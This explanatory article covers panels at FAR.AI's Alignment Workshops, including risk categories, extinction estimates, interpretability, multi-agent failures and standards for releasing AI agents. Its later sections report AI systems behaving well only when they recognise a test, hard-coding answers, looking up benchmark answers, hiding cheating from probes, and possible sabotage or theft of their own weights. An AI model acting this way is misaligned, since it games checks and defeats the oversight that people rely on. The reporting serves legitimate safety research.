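# Panel discussions at FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops: AI companies, governance and research priorities

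## The panels, the people on them and what was published

FAR.AI is an AI safety research nonprofit that started in 2022. It also runs the Alignment Workshops, a series of invitation-only meetings where people from AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits discuss the risks of advanced AI for a day or two. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, but the workshops usually also cover computer security, regulation and the conduct of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI).

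FAR.AI's *Past Events* page lists eight Alignment Workshops, from San Francisco in February 2023 to Seoul in July 2026. According to *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023), researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first one together, and 80 machine learning researchers attended. FAR.AI hosted the second in New Orleans that December, with 149 participants according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024). The San Diego workshop two years later had more than 300. Five of the eight took place alongside a major machine learning conference, when many of the likely guests were already in town. In November 2026, FAR.AI's *Events* calendar listed no upcoming Alignment Workshops, only policy conferences in Brussels and Washington.

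The programme is mostly talks. The few panels appear in FAR.AI's written accounts of four meetings: Tan's *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). AISI, in the last row of the table, is the usual abbreviation for a government institute that tests AI models and studies their risks. The UK and Korea each have one.

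| Workshop and date | Subject | Moderator | Panelists | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 21 July 2024 | "Current Issues in AI Safety" | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) | Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind), David Krueger (University of Cambridge), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University), Robert Trager (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | Full transcript and a short summary |
| Santa Cruz, 24–25 October 2024 | Governance and security | Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University) | Hamza Chaudhry, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Siméon Campos, Sella Nevo | Names and topics |
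| Santa Cruz, evening sessions | Whether current safety work is sufficient; the defeat of the bill SB 1047 | Unnamed | Unnamed | One sentence |
| San Diego, 2 December 2025 | Unstated | Unnamed | "Leading funders" of alignment research, unnamed | One sentence |
| San Diego, 2 December 2025 | "Safety at the Frontiers" | Anka Reuel (Stanford) | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), David Elson (Google DeepMind), Johannes Heidecke and Alex Beutel (OpenAI) | One sentence |
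| Seoul, 6 July 2026 | Why capable systems are still unreliable | Cynthia Chen | Stephan Rabanser (Princeton), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Summary of several paragraphs |
| Seoul, 6 July 2026 | "Global Perspectives on AI Safety" | Isabella Duan (Safe AI Forum) | Stephen Casper (Harvard), Myuhng-Joo Kim (Korea AISI), Lisa Soder (European AI Office, in a personal capacity), Cozmin Ududec (UK AISI) | Summary of several paragraphs |

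The Santa Cruz entries are borderline as panels. Hadfield's session looks more like a series of briefings than a debate. Chaudhry gave news from Washington, Rajkumar covered the UK's AI strategy, Campos the EU's AI Act, and Nevo the security of AI systems. Kwan Yee Ng then gave a talk on AI policy in China. One evening session was a "fireside chat" about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it less than a month before. San Diego also had a fireside chat, between Hadfield and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, just before the funders' panel.

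The other four workshops seem to have had no panels, or at least none that FAR.AI announced. Its session lists for the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* and the *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* consist of talks, though Ngo says the San Francisco recordings include plenty of questions and arguments from the audience. FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes more than 40 presentations in a single day, plus office hours, and its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) covers more than 30 talks. There were also smaller discussions alongside the talks. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a London attendee describes joining a discussion group on interpretability.

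### Who the panelists were

The Vienna panelists began by explaining how they came to work on AI safety. In the transcript, *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), Krueger says he had been worried about human extinction for more than 15 years. At first he thought AI was a problem for later centuries, but Geoffrey Hinton's online course in 2012 persuaded him that deep learning would make it a problem within his lifetime. He started graduate school the next year, half hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry about AI escaping control, but found that they had not thought about it. When he spoke in Vienna, he was about to leave Cambridge for the University of Montreal.

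Krakovna discovered AI safety on the web forum LessWrong while she was a graduate student at Harvard. She later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which used its early conferences to try to get safety people and machine learning people to talk to each other. By 2024 she had been at DeepMind for seven years and was working on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as manipulate people or help with a cyberattack.

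The other two came from the social sciences. Trager was a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2016, when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo made a strong impression on him and his friend Allan Dafoe. Dafoe changed fields at once, but Trager didn't until he visited Oxford in 2019. He liked everyone he met there but disagreed with much of what they told him about politics. People kept saying that alignment needed a technical solution because nobody had a solution to world peace, and he could not see how that followed.

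Hadfield is an economist and lawyer who had just taught her last law school class after 35 years. She said she came to alignment through "reverse nepotism". Her son was working on it as a graduate student, and the problem resembled what she already studied, how institutions and contracts steer people whose interests differ. Her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, sat on the opening panel in Seoul two years later.

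FAR.AI's accounts include less about the other participants. Heidecke had presented OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, in Singapore that April. Bowman had spoken on the first day in San Diego about Anthropic's study of whether one of its own models might sabotage people's work. Reuel, who moderated, studies the quality of AI benchmarks. Elson and Beutel are identified only by name and employer. Casper is listed under Harvard in the account of Seoul and under MIT on the event page. Soder works for the body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, but she was noted as speaking "personally", so her remarks do not represent that body's position.

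### What FAR.AI published

Only the Vienna panel has a transcript. After the introductions, Gleave asked the panel two questions. The first was about the core risks, and he offered three categories from his opening talk and invited disagreement. The second was about which areas of safety research were underrated and which overrated, which brought up mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The audience was meant to submit questions and vote on them through the conference app, but time ran out and the panel took none. The transcript has errors (Krueger appears as "Kreuger", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as "Nick Boston"), so a single odd word is weak evidence of what was said, but the substance is clear throughout.

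Almost nothing has been published about the San Diego panels. FAR.AI's session list for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* has 32 recordings, all of individual talks. They include separate talks by Bowman and Reuel, but none by Elson, Heidecke or Beutel. The only published sentence on "Safety at the Frontiers" covers a set of talks and the panel together, so it is not certain that all four speakers took part in both. The list for the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* in Santa Cruz also has only individual talks, 26 in total. None are from the evenings, and Ng's talk on China is the only recording from the governance session.

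It is unclear whether FAR.AI published recordings of the Seoul panels. It promised on its event page to post full sessions there and on YouTube, and said at the end of its July account that recorded talks were already on its YouTube channel. But the event page's session list was still empty in August. At the end of October, the newest items in FAR.AI's *All Recordings* index were the San Diego talks, with nothing from London or Seoul. By then no public video of either Seoul panel or either San Diego panel had turned up, though some may still appear.

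Some dates on FAR.AI's website are a day early, including those of many Santa Cruz and San Diego recordings. The Vienna transcript is dated 20 July 2024, but the panel took place on 21 July.

The record is thin partly because of a rule on reporting. FAR.AI states on its event page for Seoul, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, that the whole meeting is off the record by default, including anything people write on the event's online platforms. The exceptions are that a participant can explicitly agree that a conversation may be reported, and speakers in the plenary room can choose to go on the record, in which case the organizers tell the audience. Journalists may attend and move around freely, but they must wear press badges and may not record or take photographs unless the session is on the record or everyone present consents. Only registered press and the organizers may write about the event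 for news outlets. Anyone who breaks the rules risks removal and a bar on future events.

The page for the *London Alignment Workshop* states the same rule. FAR.AI's pages for Vienna, Santa Cruz and San Diego do not mention it, but it may still have applied there. FAR.AI reports the Seoul panelists' views by name, so presumably they agreed to that. Because of the rule, a panelist's absence from the public record tells us little, since they may have said nothing of interest or preferred to keep their remarks private. The rule also makes independent accounts scarce. The London attendee's report describes the experience warmly and in detail but attributes no opinions to anyone by name.

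### How much weight the record can bear

The Vienna panel is the only one for which the organizer's summary can be compared with what people said. Tan covers it in five sentences, naming the speakers, highlighting Hadfield's point about systems of many interacting agents, and reporting that the panelists agreed a purely technical focus was not enough. The summary describes the mood fairly, but it omits Krueger's view that developers should already have stopped what they were doing, and Hadfield's open disagreement with him about what safety work should try to fix.

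Only a summary is available for the Seoul panels. It is a much better summary, long enough to follow each panelist's reasoning, and it covers some of the differences between them. But it does not quote a full sentence from either panel, and FAR.AI chose both the wording and what to keep. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was one of the three panelists in the opening session. The summary gives him two paragraphs and the others one each, and it closes by endorsing his view that reliability is the neglected problem. This makes the summary a poor guide to who made the stronger case, though it does not make it inaccurate.

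The organizers and the panelists overlap in other ways. Gleave and Trager both sat on the programme committee for the *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, and Krakovna later joined the London committee. Three of the four Vienna panelists also gave talks in London. Most people apply to attend by filling in a form about their experience, their goals and whom they hope to meet. The London attendee held a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge, and she estimated that about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied received an invitation.

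So the panels started from a narrow range of opinion. Nobody on the Vienna panel argued that the dangers of advanced AI are overblown, and nobody in that group was likely to. The governance panel in Seoul had no one from China, although speakers from Alibaba, Fudan and Tsinghua gave talks the same day, and its one American view came from a university rather than from government. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Its disagreements are more informative, because they are between people who already accept that the problem is serious.

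The record is least complete for the AI companies. Five employees of frontier developers sat on the panels whose members FAR.AI named. One was Krakovna, whose remarks are available in full. The other four were on the same panel in San Diego, and FAR.AI has published none of what they said on it.

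## Which dangers and which research should come first

Gleave presented three kinds of risk to the Vienna panel: misuse (people using AI to do harm), misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals) and destabilization (AI disrupting the institutions society relies on). Destabilization was a recent addition. In *AGI Safety*, his talk at the New Orleans workshop seven months earlier, he had concentrated on misuse and "rogue AI". Nobody on the panel wanted to remove any of the three, and Hadfield and Krueger both said they were glad to see destabilization included. But Krueger thought such lists tend to miss where most of the danger is.

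### Between accident and misuse

People who worry about AI often sort the possible disasters into accidents and misuse. Krueger told the panel he hated the distinction, because "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen and "misuse" suggests a villain out to destroy the world. He expects a more ordinary cause, such as a developer in a hurry to make money who doesn't stop to ask whether a system could do serious damage. Or the developer sees the risk and takes it anyway, because otherwise the business will fail or another country will have the better weapons. This is usually called structural risk, a term Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used in a 2019 article.

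Krueger had made the same case more angrily in January 2023, in a post called *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that they wanted it to happen. In his view, most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Some readers disagreed about the words. One pointed out that people blame companies for accidents all the time, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Another said that newcomers tend to assume AI risk means bad people with powerful tools, so it helps to have a word for an AI doing what nobody wanted.

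Those points about vocabulary are fair, but they don't address the claim about incentives, which is the part that matters for priorities. Engineers can fix carelessness by taking more care, but that won't help if the careful ones lose the race.

Workshop speakers continued to disagree about the categories. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind told Gleave that she had four categories, including "systemic risks", which she found really hard. In Santa Cruz that October, Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, with Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) as core contributors, also has four categories: misuse, misalignment,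 mistakes and structural risks. But it focuses on technical answers to misuse and misalignment, so structural risks get little attention.

### Krueger's estimate

Krueger, the only panelist to give a number, put the risk of human extinction from AI, or something equivalent to it, at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Solving alignment perfectly, so that every AI system did exactly what its developers and users intended, would cut that perhaps in half, to about 35 to 40 percent. He considers such a solution very unrealistic.

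Krueger gave no time limit and no calculation. A world that escapes one disaster can still suffer the other, so the halving doesn't mean that half the danger comes from misalignment and half from everything else. If the two dangers were independent, a total risk of 75 per cent that fell to 37.5 per cent without misalignment would imply a 60 per cent risk from misalignment alone. On Krueger's account they aren't independent, because the competition that worries him also gives people a reason to release systems they haven't made safe. Ending the competition might therefore remove much of the misalignment risk too, but he put no figure on that.

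Other people's estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's as 10 to 20 per cent and that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as 10 to 25 per cent, though Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", which may be broader than extinction. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

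Krueger has not become as hopeful. In the same month, he wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that extinction "could be more likely than not" and called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. He now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it sees as a reckless race to superintelligence (Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*). It is hard to tell whether his estimate has changed since Vienna, because "more likely than not" could mean 70 per cent or 51 per cent.

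The remaining 35 to 40 per cent covers cases in which humanity dies out even though its machines do as they are told. Krueger later co-wrote a paper on how this could happen, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that don't, and most people lose their income and with it their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them.

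*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in this scenario and another like it, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The paper on disempowerment makes the slow route easier to follow but gives no basis for Krueger's percentage.

### Hadfield's reply

Hadfield put destabilization first. She said that societies depend on people having stable expectations about how others will behave, and that disorder does enormous harm. She was afraid of companies "dumping" AI agents (systems that act on their own to complete tasks) into markets and politics in huge numbers before anyone has thought about how they will fit in.

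Krueger agreed that stability matters but thought it was not enough, because plenty is already wrong with the world. AI could amplify existing problems such as inequality and the use of money to manipulate or coerce people. Near the end of the panel, Hadfield also said that the world is broken in lots of ways, but that nobody is going to repair politics, economics and inequality and then "stick that into the model". She said developers should instead build systems that outside institutions can govern, and that they aren't currently building the "handholds" a court or regulator would need. One of her examples was a model that could call a lawyer to find out what the law allows. She regards building this as a technical problem that researchers could be working on now.

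They are closer than the exchange makes them sound. Krueger was describing a danger, not proposing to put a repaired world into a model, and the remedies he favours, from journalism to an international ban, work from outside the AI, as hers do. They differ more on how far to trust the institutions outside it. A governable system obeys whatever courts, regulators and governments exist, so it might remain governable but be controlled by the wrong people. If those institutions already favour the rich, obedient AI could help them do it more efficiently, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Worse, they argue that institutions will stop serving ordinary people once they no longer need their labour.

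Still, Krueger's position needs something like Hadfield's. Good laws would help a country little if its AI systems had no way to take them into account. So governability looks necessary on both views, though whether it would be enough is an open question. If Krueger is right about the slow route, people also have to strengthen their institutions while they still have enough economic weight to influence them.

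### Krakovna on agents

Krakovna said she worried about all three kinds of risk. Her example of misuse was persuasion, which AI systems were already good at and someone could exploit for political or commercial ends. On misalignment, she was unsure whether to expect a system that rapidly improves itself or a slower process that people somehow lose control of. Competition between developers makes either scenario worse by making it harder to slow down.

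She thought machine learning researchers were not taking agents seriously enough. She kept meeting people who said that AI systems are just tools, or that they can't have goals because they aren't conscious. She argued that goal-directed behaviour may look quite different in a machine, and that researchers need ways to measure it without first settling whether the machine resembles a person.

In July 2024 she was encouraged that language models were "not that agentic" for how capable they were, which suggested slower progress and more time to intervene. That description was reasonable at the time but soon went out of date. In December 2025 Gleave told the San Diego workshop that coding agents had gone from niche to ubiquitous in under twelve months, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. In Seoul the following July, Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI described coding agents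 that had reproduced three of four published biology AI models from the papers alone, each in less than twelve hours and for a few hundred dollars.

This removes her reason for expecting extra time. It doesn't settle her argument with the people who call AI a tool, because being good at long tasks is different from having goals of one's own.

### Underrated and overrated

Gleave asked the panel to name an overrated area of research, meaning one where they would like to see fewer people working at the margin. Only Krueger offered an answer, and he was no longer sure of it. He said he would once have named mechanistic interpretability because it was so fashionable, but Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who used to share his doubts, seemed to have become more optimistic. Krueger also admitted that he hadn't kept up with recent results.

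More broadly, he thought the field usually spreads its talent sensibly across many approaches, with two exceptions. New researchers crowd into whatever is exciting that year, then move on to something else a couple of years later. The field also leans heavily towards technical work, which he thought was partly because most people who join are mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He wanted journalists, people who understand government, and researchers from other fields to join too. When he made this case at a summer school the day before, a listener with a technical background told him afterwards that he had left them feeling unable to contribute anything.

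His old suspicion of interpretability has held up better than he seemed to expect. On the day of the panel, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave a talk in Vienna arguing that people can reverse-engineer models into algorithms they understand. According to Tan, Nanda called interpretability an essential cornerstone of safety. A year later, Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of that effort was probably dead. In December 2025 he explained his team's change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* at the San Diego workshop, and in a longer post with his colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

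The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can label. They improved the technical scores but learned little about whether the technique was useful. Then they tried it on practical tasks. It was good at finding things nobody was looking for, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. They concluded that it didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it, which is close to Gleave's definition of overrated.

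Nanda's favourite counterexample came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The method worked even though the researchers had only a rough idea of what was going on inside the model. Nanda's team now picks problems like this one, where an experiment on current models can show whether a method works. He and his colleagues still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't say that others should stop pursuing it.

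In answer to Gleave's question, Krakovna conceded that evaluations might be drawing people in by default, as interpretability did. She still defended having lots of them, because separate groups can build them in parallel and the field can then use the best ones. The Sonnet case is awkward for this answer, because a variety of tests protects against the quirks of any single test but not against a model that can tell it is being tested. At the London workshop in 2026, she presented a way to catch scheming models with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. She most wanted more concrete threat models, meaning specific accounts of how an AI system could cause harm, along with real examples of systems going wrong. Without these, it is hard to say in advance what should make a developer stop.

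### Second-best solutions

Trager declined to rank the risks. Too much ranking leads to what he called a Hamlet problem, in which people deliberate instead of acting. He worried more about sleepwalking into a disaster, after which many experts would say they had warned about it for years when they had only had a hunch. Governments act on firmer grounds, such as a clear argument that crossing a particular line will cause a particular harm, and he feared that the field might never produce one.

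On research, Trager suspected that the field was putting too much effort into ideal solutions that may not exist. He drew an analogy with social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Theorists can respond by asking which patterns of preference are likely to occur in practice, and which method works best for those. Trager called this a very different research programme from looking for a perfect rule.

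For AI, a first-best solution would be a system that is safe whatever anyone tries to do with it. If nobody can build that, technical researchers might do more good by working on tools for governance, such as ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. The analogy is imperfect because Arrow proved an impossibility, whereas Trager only suspects one and called his conclusion plausible rather than established. Still, Nanda's change of direction fits Trager's advice quite well. Nanda's team set aside the ideal of complete understanding, without proof that it was out of reach, because partial understanding was already producing results.

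### Many agents at once

Hadfield named the behaviour of many AI systems together as a neglected research topic. She said the field was "way over focused" on aligning a single agent with someone's preferences. Economists assume that people are self-interested and ask which rules and organizations lead to a decent result anyway, rather than trying to make individuals good. Even the perfect market of economic theory needs property, contracts and a ban on using violence to get what you want. She thinks evaluating one model can't show how many will behave together, just as examining one trader can't show how a market behaves.

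Researchers have since taken up the subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose advisers included Hadfield and Gleave, describes three ways for groups of agents to fail. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The paper also lists unequal access to agents and the compounding of existing unfairness as ethical concerns, so it covers Krueger's worry as well as Hadfield's. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what institutions a market full of such agents would need.

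The clearest evidence for her view comes from two experimental papers by overlapping groups of researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026) gave business problems to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. They based ten of their twelve tasks on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, such as a case against a lender for discrimination. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. One reason was that when an agent refused to take part in a dubious proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap for the main model, and teams also wrote more harmful proposals when nobody refused.

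*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the experiment tested which one the team would give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability.

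Much of the trouble arose because each agent worked only on its own part and left the safety of the whole to others. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The measures that did were putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues changed only the organization, not the underlying model, much as Hadfield's economists would.

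These teams were very unlike a market, since every agent ran on the same model and worked towards a shared goal. Srinivasan and colleagues also wanted the teams to behave like a single well-aligned agent, so their approach still depended a good deal on aligning single agents, the work that Hadfield thought got too much attention. In Seoul, by contrast, Samuel Simko of EuroSafeAI described experiments in which models played strategic games against each other. Models that behave well on their own escalated a simulated arms race at points where a person would step back.

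## What developers should have to show before release

Krueger said on the Vienna panel that a system can be safe without anyone knowing that it is (transcript, *Current Issues in AI Safety*). Whether a system would destroy the world once switched on is a fact about the system, and assurance is the developer's justified confidence about that fact. Krueger said nobody had any idea how to reach a high level of assurance. A developer can always run more tests, look further into the model or do more theory, so checking has no natural end.

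Krueger was answering Trager, who had described a trade-off between safety and performance. Trager doubted that there would be a clear danger threshold for governments to avoid crossing. He expected that a system's useful features would also be its risky ones, and that each new safety technique would improve the trade-off only a little. Krueger thought the trade-off would never go away, because a developer could always spend more on assurance. He thought it reasonable to expect "quite a bit" of assurance, and probably some fundamental advances in technique, before anyone deploys a system that seems dangerous. He said "we should stop", and he counted GPT-4, which OpenAI had released sixteen months earlier, among such systems.

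The point about endless checking can't support that conclusion alone, since it would count against releasing anything, even harmless software such as a spelling checker. The call to stop also depends on his judgement that the available methods were too weak for systems that powerful. GPT-4 has caused no catastrophe since then, but that doesn't refute him, because he claimed only that nobody could rule one out beforehand.

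Krakovna wanted developers to decide in advance on concrete red lines that would make them stop. A red line could be a particular behaviour, or a property showing itself in a particular way, that would indicate a developer was too close to a dangerous system. She had in mind documents such as responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to safeguards as their models become more capable. Her own team was still trying to work out what the red lines should be.

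Red lines reverse Krueger's burden of proof, because they let a developer carry on until a test shows danger, whereas he would have it hold back until it has good evidence of safety. Red lines therefore work only if the tests detect the danger. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI gave an example of how a test can mislead, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79 per cent, which looked like a small improvement, but the older model had taken longer to think. With equal thinking time, the gap was large. A model could therefore stay under a red line when tested with little computation and cross it when given more.

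### Accuracy and reliability

At the opening panel in Seoul, the moderator, Cynthia Chen, asked why systems that beat people on most benchmarks still fail in everyday use. Rabanser answered that aviation, nuclear and car engineers never certify a system on one accuracy figure. He proposed measuring AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety, and said that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely changed.

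The evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

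| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run |
| Robustness | Injected faults into a fifth of tool calls, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still tripped many of them |
| Predictability | Asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which answers were wrong |
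| Operational safety | Had another model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most accurate completed 80 per cent and scored 0.85. "Close to flat" fairly describes the results on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, but it understates the combined result. It also leaves out operational safety, which the researchers report separately so that rare disasters aren't lost in an average. The least accurate agent scored 0.77 for safety, and the most accurate had an almost perfect score.

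However, about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, and the formula for predictability partly rewards accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its success rate. The three most accurate agents scored only about a point above their own success rates. The overall score therefore probably exaggerates how much reliability has improved, which supports Rabanser's main claim.

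The study is small and doesn't cover deliberate attacks or misaligned goals. Rabanser and his colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user never wanted. High scores would therefore leave much of Krueger's question unanswered.

They suggest that an organization could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a supervised trial to real work, and raise them as the agent acts more independently. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but it shouldn't have unsupervised access to a customer database. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They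 acknowledged that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

### Gleave's 99 per cent

Gleave wanted a technical standard that would give more than 99 per cent confidence that a system is safe if its developer followed the standard. He hoped that regulation, market incentives and voluntary commitments would together get everyone to adopt it. The 99 per cent is the level of confidence that the system is safe, not its success rate. An agent that deleted a company's records on one task in a hundred would be far from safe. FAR.AI's account doesn't give the failure rate that Gleave would accept.

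He gave two reasons for the lack of progress. Developers know how to increase capability with more computation and data, but have no comparable method for reliability. And the failures that matter are rare, so even a year of testing may not reveal much.

A worked example, added here and not taken from the panel, shows why rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that an agent wrongly deletes a database in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a deletion would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance falls to 1 per cent after about 46,000 tasks, so the developer needs that many trials without a failure. A single deletion raises the number to about 66,000. After 1,000 clean trials, the developer could claim only that the rate is below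 about 1 in 220. Showing a rate below one in a million takes 4.6 million clean trials.

A large company could afford 46,000 runs of a short task. It would be harder to make the trials independent and representative of real use, as the calculation assumes. Thousands of test tasks written by the same team may share a blind spot, in which case they provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent tasks. Customers phrase things in ways the testers didn't think of, and attackers search for any input that works. An update to the model may make the old trials irrelevant. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported in Seoul that models complied with instructions more often when they thought someone was monitoring them, and that the difference grew with the stated chance of monitoring.

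Gleave's remedy was to treat safety as engineering. He would build systems from parts that developers can test separately, predict the systems' safety properties and test those predictions, and use probes to look inside the model for information that isn't visible in its output.

Testing safeguards separately could take far fewer trials. In the earlier example, two safeguards that each miss fewer than 1 attack in 100 would together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, provided they fail independently. Establishing each safeguard's rate with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460 trials without a miss, or fewer than a thousand in total, compared with about 46,000 for testing the combined system directly. But an attack that gets past one safeguard may well get past the next. Gleave said that FAR.AI's testers now rarely get through all the defences of the leading proprietary models. They usually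 find that every layer fails except one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system.

Developers also can't treat a clean result from a probe as proof of safety if they trained the model against that probe. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI told the workshop that when developers penalize a model for what a probe detects, training harder against the probe mostly teaches the model to hide it. At some settings, though, the method did produce honest work where the model would otherwise have cheated.

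Hadfield-Menell was worried about the goals developers train models on. He had asked a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem, and on its first attempt the agent got a perfect solution by writing the answer into the prompt. He thinks this happens because developers train models on goals that a computer can score, rather than the goals people care about, which nobody knows how to score. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, has made the problem worse as it has become a standard part of training. He said he and the rest of the safety field had been slow to take the problem seriously, and he called for systems that can reason about their own uncertainty as they work.

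The same thing happened in Rabanser's study, where his team found many cases of agents going straight to a website that hosted the GAIA answers. The team blocked the common sites and put a file containing the answers out of the agents' reach. Any standard with an automatic score encourages this, so developers would need to keep some of the tests out of training and have people read what the agents did.

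### What one company has shown

It's hard to tell what the companies themselves would say developers should have to show, because FAR.AI's written account of their San Diego panel doesn't report what anyone said. Bowman's separate talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), describes what one of the companies had done.

Anthropic had just published a roughly 60-page report on whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as by tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. Bowman said the company called the document a risk report because the term "safety case" suggests rigour based on decades of failure statistics, which AI doesn't yet have.

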